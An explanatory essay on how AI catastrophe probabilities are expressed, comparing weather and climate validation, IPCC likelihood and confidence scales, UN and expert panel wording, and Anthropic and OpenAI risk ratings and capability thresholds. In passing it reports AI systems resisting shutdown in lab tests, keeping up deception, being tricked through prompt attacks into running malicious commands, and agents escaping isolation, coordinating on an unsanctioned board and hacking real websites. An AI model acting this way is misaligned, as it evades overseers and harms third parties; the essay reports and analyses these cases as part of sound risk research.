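# Communicating AI risk probabilities when no validated predictive model exists

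## What an AI risk probability rests on when no model can be tested

Researchers, companies and governments that assess severe risks from artificial intelligence often express them as the probability that AI causes a defined disaster by a given date. In many technical fields, such probabilities come from models with a track record. No such model exists for AI catastrophe, so the estimates rest on argument, analogy and expert judgment. Whether and how to report these estimates as numbers is a general problem in risk analysis, and climate scientists have long worked on a milder version of it.

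In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected two groups' estimates of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The median initial estimate was 0.1% among skeptics and 25% in the "concerned" group, a 250-fold gap. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which estimate is more accurate, and waiting will not help much. The chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe is 99.9% on the skeptics' figure and 75% on the concerned group's, so that outcome would favor the skeptics' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. A catastrophe would favor the concerned group's figure by 250 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to be useful.

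### Weather, climate and AI

A predictive model is validated when people have checked its forecasts of the outcome in question, or of closely related outcomes, against what happened. Weather forecasting is the clearest example. The Met Office (2026), Britain's national weather service, checks its forecasts at around 120 sites. In spring 2026, its next-day maximum temperature forecasts were within 2°C of the observed value 95% of the time, and its five-day forecasts 77% of the time. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) tracks the forecasting skill of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts back to 1981.

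Forecasters can check probabilities in the same way, provided there are enough of them. As NC State's *What does chance of rain actually mean* explains, rain should fall on 10 of every 100 days that carry a 10% forecast, so one wet day does not make the forecast wrong. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, tested for this match between stated probability and observed frequency, called calibration, in almost 13 million rain forecasts from three US providers, covering 734 stations over two years. The National Weather Service's three-day forecasts for the warm season averaged 15.8%, but rain fell 21.9% of the time. The Weather Channel's eight- and nine-day forecasts were less accurate than quoting the average frequency of rain every day. Neither fault is visible in any single forecast, but a user who knew these results could correct for the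 National Weather Service's error and ignore The Weather Channel's eight- and nine-day forecasts.

Climate projections can't be checked against a steady stream of results, because climate is the statistics of weather, usually over 30 years. *Earth Virtualization Engines* (2023) notes that modelers have only one history of climate change to test against, that they typically tune their models to it, and that nobody can wait 30 years to find out whether a projection was right. *ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes substitute tests for models that project the climate of 2050. A model must respect physical constraints such as the conservation of energy, and it must reproduce climates very unlike today's, including the Last Interglacial 127,000 years ago and the Last Glacial Maximum 21,000 years ago. It must also match observations from after 2015, which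 modelers did not have when they tuned the current generation of physical models. The paper treats matching this short recent record as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a projection.

Some older climate projections can now be checked more directly, against the warming that followed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, made this comparison for 17 projections, the earliest from 1970. Ten were consistent with the warming after publication, and the number rose to 14 when the comparison accounted for the actual greenhouse gases and other influences, which the modelers could not have known. This is a harder test than reproducing the past, because a model's fit to old records may come partly from tuning.

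The two counts differ because a projection is a "what if" statement. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, split the gap between a projection and the observed outcome into two parts:

observed gap = (projection − what would have happened in the assumed scenario) + (what would have happened in the assumed scenario − what did happen)

Part of a projection's error comes from the model itself, and part comes from the world following a different scenario from the one assumed. The two can cancel. One of the 1970 projections that Hausfather and colleagues examined overestimated the warming from a given amount of greenhouse gas forcing, but it also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, and its temperatures came out about right. Howerton and Lessler note that modelers rarely evaluate scenario projections afterward, since usually none of the assumed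 scenarios comes true exactly.

Climate models are well validated for global average temperature over a few decades, and less so for things like regional rainfall. Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe have less validation than that. There are no repeated events to count and no earlier epoch that could be used to test an estimate under different conditions. Climate models can rely on conservation of energy, but no accepted equations connect what an AI system can do with what then happens to a society. AI systems also change every year, which makes the existing data less useful. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend fitted to deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current technology and not the future technology that worries people. The scenario problem also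 applies, because the outcome depends on what developers and governments do in the meantime, and people who give a single figure seldom state what they assumed about that.

When no model can be tested, an AI risk probability is an argument-based estimate, which someone reaches by reasoning from premises, analogies or partial evidence. Such an estimate can be careful and well informed, but it has no accuracy score, so readers have to examine the reasoning to judge how far to trust it.

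### What the number means

A probability can be either a frequency, meaning the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of similar cases, or a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a particular person expects something given what that person knows. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes how risk analysts give a degree of belief a definite meaning by comparing it with a familiar chance event. For example, someone who gives an outcome a 25% probability is as unsure of it as of getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin.

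A rain forecast expresses how strongly the forecaster expects rain tomorrow. Over thousands of days, it also becomes a claim about how often it rains, which is why Bickel and colleagues could grade it. The 0.1% and the 25% are degrees of belief about an event that will happen once or not at all. The coin comparison gives these numbers a clear enough meaning, so people who call them meaningless go too far, but there is no long run of similar cases to check them against.

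Uncertainty also comes in two kinds, which risk analysts call aleatory and epistemic and which plain English calls randomness and ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, separates them with a die. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. What is the chance of rolling a star? One of the three known faces has a star, so 1/3 is a reasonable answer. If the question is how much of the die you know to favor a star, the answer is 1/6, because only one face of the six certainly has one. If it is how much of the die could favor a star, the answer is 4/6, because only two faces certainly do not. (Lohn's names for the last two measures are Belief and Plausibility.)

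Suppose someone sees three faces of a die, one of which has a star, and estimates the chance of rolling a star. The roll is random, and no amount of study will change that. The person also doesn't know what is on the hidden faces. Depending on how many of them have stars, the true chance is 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 or 4/6, and turning the die over would settle which. The person can answer 1/3 by assuming that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones, but that assumption may be wrong. A second person who has seen all six faces and counted two stars would also answer 1/3. Anyone who hears only the number cannot tell whether it is this exact answer or the first person's estimate, which could have been off by a factor of two in either direction. Lohn considers ignorance the dominant form of uncertainty about existential risk from AI and expects it to remain so for some time. That seems right, so a bare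 figure for AI catastrophe resembles the first person's 1/3 much more than the second's.

Even the first person knew that the object was a die with six faces. In most real problems, somebody has to assume the equivalent, and the assumption may be wrong. Doubt about whether the model or argument has the right form, as opposed to doubt about the numbers that go into it, is called structural uncertainty. Climate scientists face it too. Running one climate model many times from slightly different starting points shows how much of a change is natural fluctuation, but not whether that model or a rival one has the better structure.

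titotal gives an example in which the data are about as good as one could hope for. Researchers had compiled the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the tolls followed a power law, a pattern that makes a straight line when both axes of the graph are logarithmic. Extending that line until the toll equals the whole human population gives a probability of extinction by terrorism, over the next 50 years, of 3 in a billion. titotal does not recommend taking this seriously. The slope of the line had varied a good deal within the 50 years, which is uncertainty about a number. The larger worry is about form. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation runs for another seven, and if the true relationship bends very slightly downward instead of staying straight, the answer falls by a factor of 1,000 or more. Thousands more attacks of ordinary size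 would pin down the slope and still not show whether the line bends far beyond them.

The two groups at 0.1% and 25% appear to differ in much the same way. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the precedent that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The groups have different models of what kind of event the arrival of advanced AI would be, and it is not obvious that better measurements of today's systems would show which model is right.

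### Where the data stop

This does not apply equally to every claim about AI risk. Cyber intrusions, as Lohn notes, are common enough to yield statistics, and analysts can trace the events that led to them. Ordinary probability therefore works tolerably well for intrusions, even though analysts don't fully know attackers' motives or new methods. A score on a fixed benchmark is a frequency, the share of tasks a model gets right. People can also count how often an AI agent breaks a stated rule in a defined test, and they can repeat the test and check the count.

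Extrapolation begins when someone uses such a count to support a claim about an outcome that has never occurred. Lohn discusses two results of this kind. In one, models that had behaved deceptively kept up the deception 85% of the time. In the other, models advocated the use of tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. Both figures are valid frequencies for their experiments. Estimating a probability of catastrophe from the first would also require knowing when a model would start to deceive in ordinary use and how society would respond. For the second, one would need to know how real crises develop and how far leaders would defer to a machine's advice. One would also have to adjust for the simulated setting, a contest between two powers modeled on the years 1958 to 1962, because today's world has several powers. Experiments like these do replace some ignorance with measurable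 randomness, but most of what a catastrophe estimate depends on is still unmeasured. Readers can easily miss this when they see a figure as high as 95% and don't ask what it is a percentage of.

Many risks can be estimated only partly from evidence. Another of titotal's examples is an asteroid the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs. There is enough evidence to estimate how often one hits the Earth, but no reliable empirical way to estimate whether humanity would manage to deflect it. AI risk assessments often combine a measured first step with a guessed last one, and multiplying the steps together gives a result no more trustworthy than the guess.

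Analysts disagree about how to report a risk estimate when no model can be tested. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses two scales, one for how likely an outcome is and one for how much confidence the evidence and expert agreement justify. Many forecasters prefer a single numerical probability, however rough, because it at least makes their view clear. Others would publish no probability; titotal thinks existential risk estimates are more likely to confuse than to inform. Lohn would keep asking for probabilities but add separate measures of ignorance. Some decision methods need no probability because they look for policies that perform acceptably across many possible futures. The choice depends largely on whether forecasters have shown skill on similar questions, how much weight agreement among models or experts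 deserves, and what readers understand from each format.

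## How official reports and AI developers word their risk judgments

Official documents about severe AI risk seldom give a probability of catastrophe. Expert panels write that something "may" happen. AI companies describe the risk from their own models with words such as "low", or announce that a model has crossed a threshold. A reader can ask what probability each of these statements conveys, what evidence supports it, and whether any event could show it to be wrong.

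### What the expert panels write

Two international groups assess AI for governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarizes the science with contributions from more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a representative to its advisory panel. The 40 members of a separate panel, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, wrote the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026). Yoshua Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

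The UN panel's executive summary warns that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Strictly, "may" fits any probability above zero, and the summary defines no likelihood or confidence scale to narrow it. The skeptics who put existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned group who put it at 25% could both accept this sentence, and neither a catastrophe nor a century without one would prove it false. This vagueness probably makes it easier for the panel's 40 members to agree on the wording.

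The panel reports that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and that attackers tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Other researchers can check these results by repeating the tests. The panel also makes a testable forecast that if the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, agents will soon handle work that takes programmers days or weeks. On loss of control, however, the panel writes only that the risk "grows significantly" as people give systems more freedom to act. It doesn't say how large the risk is to begin with. A tripling from 0.1% and a tripling from 10% would both be significant growth, but they would call for very different policies.

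Bengio and colleagues handle the same subject by reporting that expert views on the likelihood of losing control vary widely. This is a finding about experts, and a survey could show it to be wrong. It gives a policymaker a good reason to distrust anyone's single figure, but it doesn't convey whether the experts range from 0.1% to 1% or from 0.1% to 90%. For the years to 2030 the report describes several courses that AI progress could plausibly take, from a slowdown to a sharp acceleration, and leaves the reader to decide how much weight each deserves. (Scenarios have other uses in planning, which don't depend on weights.)

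Both panels explain their position with what they call an evidence dilemma. Policymakers need evidence before they make major decisions, but AI develops faster than the evidence accumulates, so if they wait for it, it might be too late to act. Acting early is also risky, because governments may commit to measures that turn out not to work. The United Nations panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and recommends harder and more realistic tests, methods for examining how models work internally, and monitoring after release.

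These should help with harms that build up gradually, such as fraud or cyberattacks, where early cases give warning of later ones. They help less with a one-time catastrophe, since the tests don't cover most of what determines its probability. The dilemma helps explain the panels' wording, because people who must warn before the evidence is available, and who don't want to claim more than they know, will tend to write "may". But a minister deciding how much money or delay a precaution is worth needs at least a rough probability of the harm, which "may" doesn't provide.

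### Risk levels without a scale

AI developers go a step further than the panels, because they rank risks by size. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a risk report every three to six months. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a summary table with one overall rating for each of four dangers:

- sabotage by an AI model inside an organization that relies on it: "very low but not negligible"
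- automated research that speeds up progress dangerously: "very low"
- help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons: "very low but not negligible"
- help with new kinds of such weapons: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"

The table gives no numbers or time period, and the event is not precisely defined. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems as examples, and deliberately does not adopt a statutory definition with specific thresholds. The ratings rank the risk from new weapons above the risk from sabotage and rule out a high probability, but readers cannot tell whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million. The target is also imprecise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing these dangers, sets out what it would take across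 the industry to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low".

In a footnote on sabotage, Anthropic says it gives priority to forms that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example "a 50%+ proportional increase". It doesn't state the baseline probability. A reader who puts the baseline at 0.1% would get 0.15% after a 50% increase, while a reader who puts it at 25% would get 37.5%. So when Anthropic rates the risk from sabotage as very low, it means a very low risk of raising that unstated probability by half or more.

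The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment more broadly, meaning cases where a model's own processing leads toward things that a reasonable, fully informed person would object to. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August edition defines risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so a low probability can still mean a high expected harm. For example, a 0.1% chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive has an expected toll of 8 million deaths. Few people would call that a low expected harm, though many would call 0.1% a low probability. Someone who reads "low risk" as "low probability" could therefore assume a far higher probability than the company intends.

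Because these terms have no defined boundaries, it is also hard to tell when a risk judgment has changed within one category or moved into another. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to be higher than before but still very low. For its successor, Mythos 5, Anthropic rated alignment risk "low" in the published summary but "very low" in the body of the same document, then corrected the summary on June 25 (Anthropic, 2026). If each term had been tied to a number, a reader could have worked out which rating was the mistake.

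Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of the risk after recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz explains the change slightly differently, saying that the report's claims still implied a very low risk but Anthropic chose the higher rating out of caution because it had become less sure. Anthropic gave the same reason in September, citing "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

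When a risk is very small, a rise in the estimated risk is hard to separate from a rise in uncertainty. Suppose, for illustration, that an argument for safety implies a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is sound and a 1 in 100 chance if it has a serious flaw. Someone who thinks such a flaw is 1% likely should estimate the total risk at about 0.02%. If the incidents raise that 1% to 10%, the estimate becomes about 0.11%, more than five times as high, although no step of the argument has changed. So Axios could fairly describe a rise. But the February report stated the uncertainty separately, calling one danger low "with substantial uncertainty", while the August report included the uncertainty in the level itself. "Low" therefore may not mean the same thing in the two reports. The IPCC uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence partly to avoid this problem.

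### What a threshold measures

OpenAI's best-known ratings describe a model's capabilities, not the size of a risk. Its Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was then preparing. By September 3, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had introduced GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. This means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing it at every stage.

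"Cannot rule out" is a statement about the burden of proof. It is consistent with either a 5% or a 95% chance that the model has the capability, and it is meant to trigger precautions before anyone knows whether it does. "Meets the threshold" is a much stronger claim, and people can test it by giving the model the tools and watching what it does. The two announcements came less than four weeks apart. Questions about capability can be settled that quickly, which is an advantage over questions about catastrophe.

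"Critical" sounds like a warning about harm. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) correctly described the rating as a measure of what the model can do, but Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* called it a "threat level" and said OpenAI was going ahead "despite these unprecedented security risks". This misreading is understandable because "critical" is also the highest level on Britain's official terrorism threat scale, where it means an attack is highly likely in the near future.

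The rating covers only the model's capability. Estimating the probability of serious harm would also require estimating how likely someone with bad intentions is to gain access, get around the safeguards, defeat the defenders and do lasting damage. OpenAI tightened isolation and monitoring for Astra and restricted its most advanced cybersecurity functions, so a Critical model behind good protections could well be less dangerous than a weaker model without any. Defenders can also use the same capability to find and repair flaws.

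Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has the same structure. It defines "critical capability levels" as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes countermeasures. The levels therefore describe models without countermeasures, whereas the public mostly uses models that have them.

Outsiders can check whether a model has crossed a risk threshold only if the threshold is clearly defined. In a November 2026 biology exercise, graders estimated that people without Claude Mythos 5.2 would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with it, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next threshold for biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside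 the company could tell what higher number would have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also revised the definitions of two thresholds, for automated research and for new chemical and biological weapons, between its February and August reports. A company may have good reasons to revise a definition as understanding improves, but if it can do so as results come in, its conclusion that a model has not crossed a threshold is closer to a judgment than a measurement.

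### Five specimens

The phrases below are typical of the different kinds of wording. The defined word comes from climate science, for comparison.

| Wording | Source | Kind | Probability it conveys | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a 50%+ proportional increase" in the likelihood of catastrophe | Anthropic, February 2026 | Numerical | A ratio with no baseline | Nothing, because it marks out a danger and predicts nothing |
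| "very unlikely" | IPCC | Defined word | 0 to 10% | Too many such outcomes coming true, over many findings |
| "very low but not negligible" | Anthropic, February 2026 | Undefined word | Something small | A false premise in the argument, or a catastrophe |
| "Critical" | OpenAI, September 2026 | Threshold | None, since it describes a capability | Tests in which the model fails |
| "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | United Nations panel, July 2026 | No likelihood | Anything above zero | Nothing |

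The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods. They may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate", a pair of words such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a range of percentages beside a range of damage in euros. A company can therefore comply by using a word it has not defined. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do. They may add estimates of the risk itself, but the decision can still depend mainly on a capability threshold.

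### Safety cases and the confidence in them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The author states a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each, so that a critic can point to the exact step that fails. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August report is close to this form, with eight numbered claims and many subclaims. As Mowshowitz explains, it splits the risk from each type of misalignment into three factors:

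risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

Each factor then gets a verbal rating. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that there is severe misalignment that appears across a broad range of situations and has so far escaped notice, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate the resulting catastrophic harm. One reader might take these phrases to mean 1% and 75%, and another 10% and 55%. If the second figure is the share of harm stopped, the first reader multiplies 1% by the remaining 25% and gets 0.25%, while the other multiplies 10% by 45% and gets 4.5%. Both readings are reasonable, yet the results differ by a factor of 18 before anyone has estimated the harm. Such differences in interpretation can compound over a long verbal argument, even when each phrase seems clear.

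The claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave, an examination of the training process, and direct tests of alignment. Anthropic says two of them make the misalignment "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they don't all fail together, but here they might. Much of the evidence is an absence of observed bad behavior, which is reassuring only if the models can't hide it. Anthropic's first claim is that the models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, and according to Mowshowitz, the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it is false, and a 20% chance of hidden misalignment in that case. The probability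 of hidden misalignment is then at least 2%, however good the rest of the evidence looks.

In an earlier safety case, the pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) was more specific about where it was confident. It argued that the evidence gave "strong reassurance" against harms that would require the model to work reliably for a long time and evade detection, but "less reassurance" against harms from one-off actions. These phrases aren't probabilities, but they show where the argument is weaker, which helps someone deciding what to monitor.

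Outside reviewers can check the steps in a developer's argument. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little sabotage risk. It agreed with the rating of "very low but not negligible", but found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Because METR relied partly on that record, its agreement supports the rating more than it supports Anthropic's argument. A few weeks without major incidents are decent evidence that a model doesn't often cause serious trouble, but they can't distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from a 1 in 100,000 chance.

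METR was more critical of the February rating for automated research. Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR did not consider this adequate support for "very low". The wording in the summary table was nearly the same as for sabotage and did not show that the evidence was much weaker.

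Limited access also weakens reviewers' agreement as evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal version of the August edition. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Reviewers in this position can judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they can't easily check whether the premises are true.

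In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of biological weapons "very low but not negligible", partly because it used classifiers, automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that these filters had been off for 11 months in conversations with contractors, about 133 million exchanges, and that Anthropic revised its rating in August. This gap in the rating's support could be found without anyone building a weapon. Anthropic's misalignment case similarly relies on the company noticing when its models misbehave. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic had run an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, and that it found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

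## The case for paired scales of likelihood and confidence

When Anthropic raised its alignment rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, one word described both the size of the risk and the company's growing doubt about its estimate. The IPCC rates likelihood and confidence on separate scales. It also ties words such as "unlikely" to fixed numerical ranges, which is useful, but for AI the most valuable part of its system is probably the rules on when authors should not give a probability.

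The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the procedure in four pages. The IPCC kept the framework for its Sixth Assessment.

### From evidence to a likelihood

An author team starts with the evidence for a finding, which can be theory, observations, model results or expert judgment. The team considers how much evidence there is, how good it is and whether it is consistent, then rates it limited, medium or robust. Several independent lines of good evidence usually count as robust. The team also rates agreement across the scientific community, not only within the team, as low, medium or high. Both ratings are needed because a handful of weak studies can reach the same result without persuading most experts.

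Next, the team combines the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Confidence rises with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, and two teams could reasonably choose different levels for the same pair of ratings. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team assigns no confidence level and reports only the two ratings. Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask teams to reserve "low" and "very low" confidence for subjects of major concern, and to explain why they are raising those subjects.

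Likelihood comes last, and only if the team can put a number on the uncertainty. The number can come from statistics, from models or from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. The team can then use one of these terms:

| Term | Probability | Term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
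| Extremely likely* | 95–100% | Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| More likely than not* | more than 50% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |

*An extra term, which authors may use where it fits.

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". An author who writes "likely" claims only that the probability is roughly 66% or more. A team that can defend a narrower range, such as 90 to 95%, should print the numbers instead of the word.

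Most findings have either a likelihood or a level of confidence. Authors may omit the confidence rating only when their confidence is high or very high, so a likelihood on its own implies at least high confidence. Readers who don't know this convention will miss the implied rating.

For every key finding, the authors also write a traceable account, which records the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind the rating so that others can check it. The IPCC had a recent reason to want such records. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* (2014) recalls that the IPCC's previous assessment gave 2035 instead of 2350 as the date by which the Himalayan glaciers might disappear. A record of where that date came from would have made the error easier to catch.

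Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. They also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty. Both problems would probably be worse for a panel on AI catastrophe, since it would have fewer observations to correct its members' views.

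### When authors should not give a probability

Mastrandrea and colleagues list six situations, ordered from least to most knowledge, and match each with the kind of statement authors may make.

| Criterion | What the authors know | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The quantity is ambiguous, or the processes behind it are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement terms only, with the factors that govern the outcome |
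| B | The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement terms |
| C | The order of magnitude | The same as for B, plus confidence in any assumption that strongly affects the result |
| D | A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence only |
| E | The probability of an event or a set of outcomes | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
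| F | A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, including the tails, with the same level of confidence |

For D, E and F, authors must also estimate how much structural uncertainty could matter.

Criterion A matters most for AI catastrophe. It applies when authors don't understand the process that would produce an outcome, and in that case they must not assign a likelihood or a level of confidence. Instead, they report how much evidence exists and how far experts agree, and then describe what the outcome depends on.

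Under a related rule, authors may not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Suppose a team has no idea whether some future AI system would resist being shut down in a crisis. If the team answered "about as likely as not", it would be claiming a probability between 33 and 66%, even though the phrase seems neutral. Anyone who planned on that basis would be relying on knowledge that the team doesn't have. The same reasoning should apply to "unlikely", which is also a claim about the odds, though it may sound modest.

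Authors can sometimes assign a likelihood to part of a range and withhold it from the rest. The IPCC's 2007 report did this for climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. It called 2 to 4.5°C the likely range and anything below 1.5°C very unlikely. It gave no likelihood for values above 4.5°C, which its authors could not exclude but did not understand well enough to quantify. Planners would most want a likelihood for these high values because they are the dangerous ones, but the report at least made clear that it was missing.

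### Why confidence has no numbers

The IPCC arrived at this design by trial and error. Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote its first common guidance in 2000, for the Third Assessment. Their confidence scale was numerical, with "very high confidence" meaning 95% or more and "very low confidence" meaning 5% or less. They also introduced the traceable account. In that assessment, the IPCC's working group on physical science used its own likelihood scale, while the group on the impacts of climate change stayed close to the guidance.

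The IPCC (2005) then gave its authors two scales, one for the likelihood that an event would happen and one for confidence that an analysis or statement was correct. "High confidence" meant about an 8 out of 10 chance of being correct, and "medium confidence" about 5 out of 10. With numbers on both scales, some authors treated them as interchangeable. An author who wrote "medium confidence" because little was known had also claimed about a 5 out of 10 chance of being correct.

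In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that IPCC authors give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with sufficient evidence, and stop using the confidence scale to give subjective probabilities to ill-defined ones. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), which compares the old rules with the new, a purely qualitative confidence scale keeps readers from interpreting confidence as a probability.

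Many published estimates of AI catastrophe are subjective probabilities of outcomes that people define differently, which is close to what the council wanted to stop. Its advice doesn't show that such estimates are worthless, but anyone who cites the IPCC as a model for AI has to accept that IPCC authors would not have printed most of these numbers as findings.

### Three AI findings

The procedure is easier to judge when applied to actual claims. The ratings below are illustrative, and another team might choose somewhat different ones.

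The first claim is that AI agents sometimes work around restrictions. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the previous month. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October 2026, described Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

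These cases involve two developers and different tasks. An outside evaluator investigated one set, and a company disclosed the other although it had little to gain. A team could rate the evidence robust and the agreement high. Mastrandrea and colleagues let authors state a finding as fact when the evidence is overwhelming, and the finding that AI agents sometimes work around restrictions meets that standard.

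We can be so confident in that sentence partly because it claims so little, and a few documented cases are enough to make "sometimes" true. The IPCC told its authors in 2005 not to trivialize a statement just to raise their confidence in it. It would be more useful to know how often agents do this in ordinary work, but the incidents don't provide a rate because nobody has published the number of comparable tasks in which nothing went wrong. Researchers can count violations on a fixed test and report a probability under criterion E, but for ordinary use they might at present be able to estimate only an order of magnitude under criterion C, if companies released enough of their logs.

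The second claim, that AI helps novices cause serious biological harm, combines a statement about what AI contributes with one about what people then do. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest rating causes and effects separately in such cases, since one may be much better supported than the other.

The evidence on AI's contribution is moderate. Anthropic's November exercise suggests that AI makes some of the work faster, but the teams' reports scored poorly for feasibility, and results for teams don't transfer directly to a novice working alone. Criterion B applies because the direction of the effect seems clear but its size doesn't. An assessment team might rate both evidence and agreement medium and write, "AI speeds up some of the planning that a biological attack would require (medium confidence)."

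The second half of the claim has weaker support. A novice would also have to want to cause harm, get past the developer's safeguards, obtain materials and succeed at laboratory work. There is no public record of a person doing all this with AI's help, and success rates from written exercises are weak evidence about the later steps. Authors using the paired scales would probably have to call the evidence limited and agreement low, and assign no confidence level. This seems less informative than Anthropic's "very low but not negligible", but the difference is smaller than it looks because Anthropic never defined the range of its phrase.

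The third claim is that loss of control over AI causes a global catastrophe this century. Nobody has observed such an event, the mechanism is disputed, and the median estimates that Rosenberg and colleagues collected from their two groups differ by a factor of 250. The claim falls under criterion A. A team could write, "Whether loss of control will cause a global catastrophe this century depends on how capable AI systems become, whether developers can detect hidden aims, how much authority people give these systems, and whether people can still shut them down (limited evidence, low agreement)." The team would then explain which observations could change its assessment.

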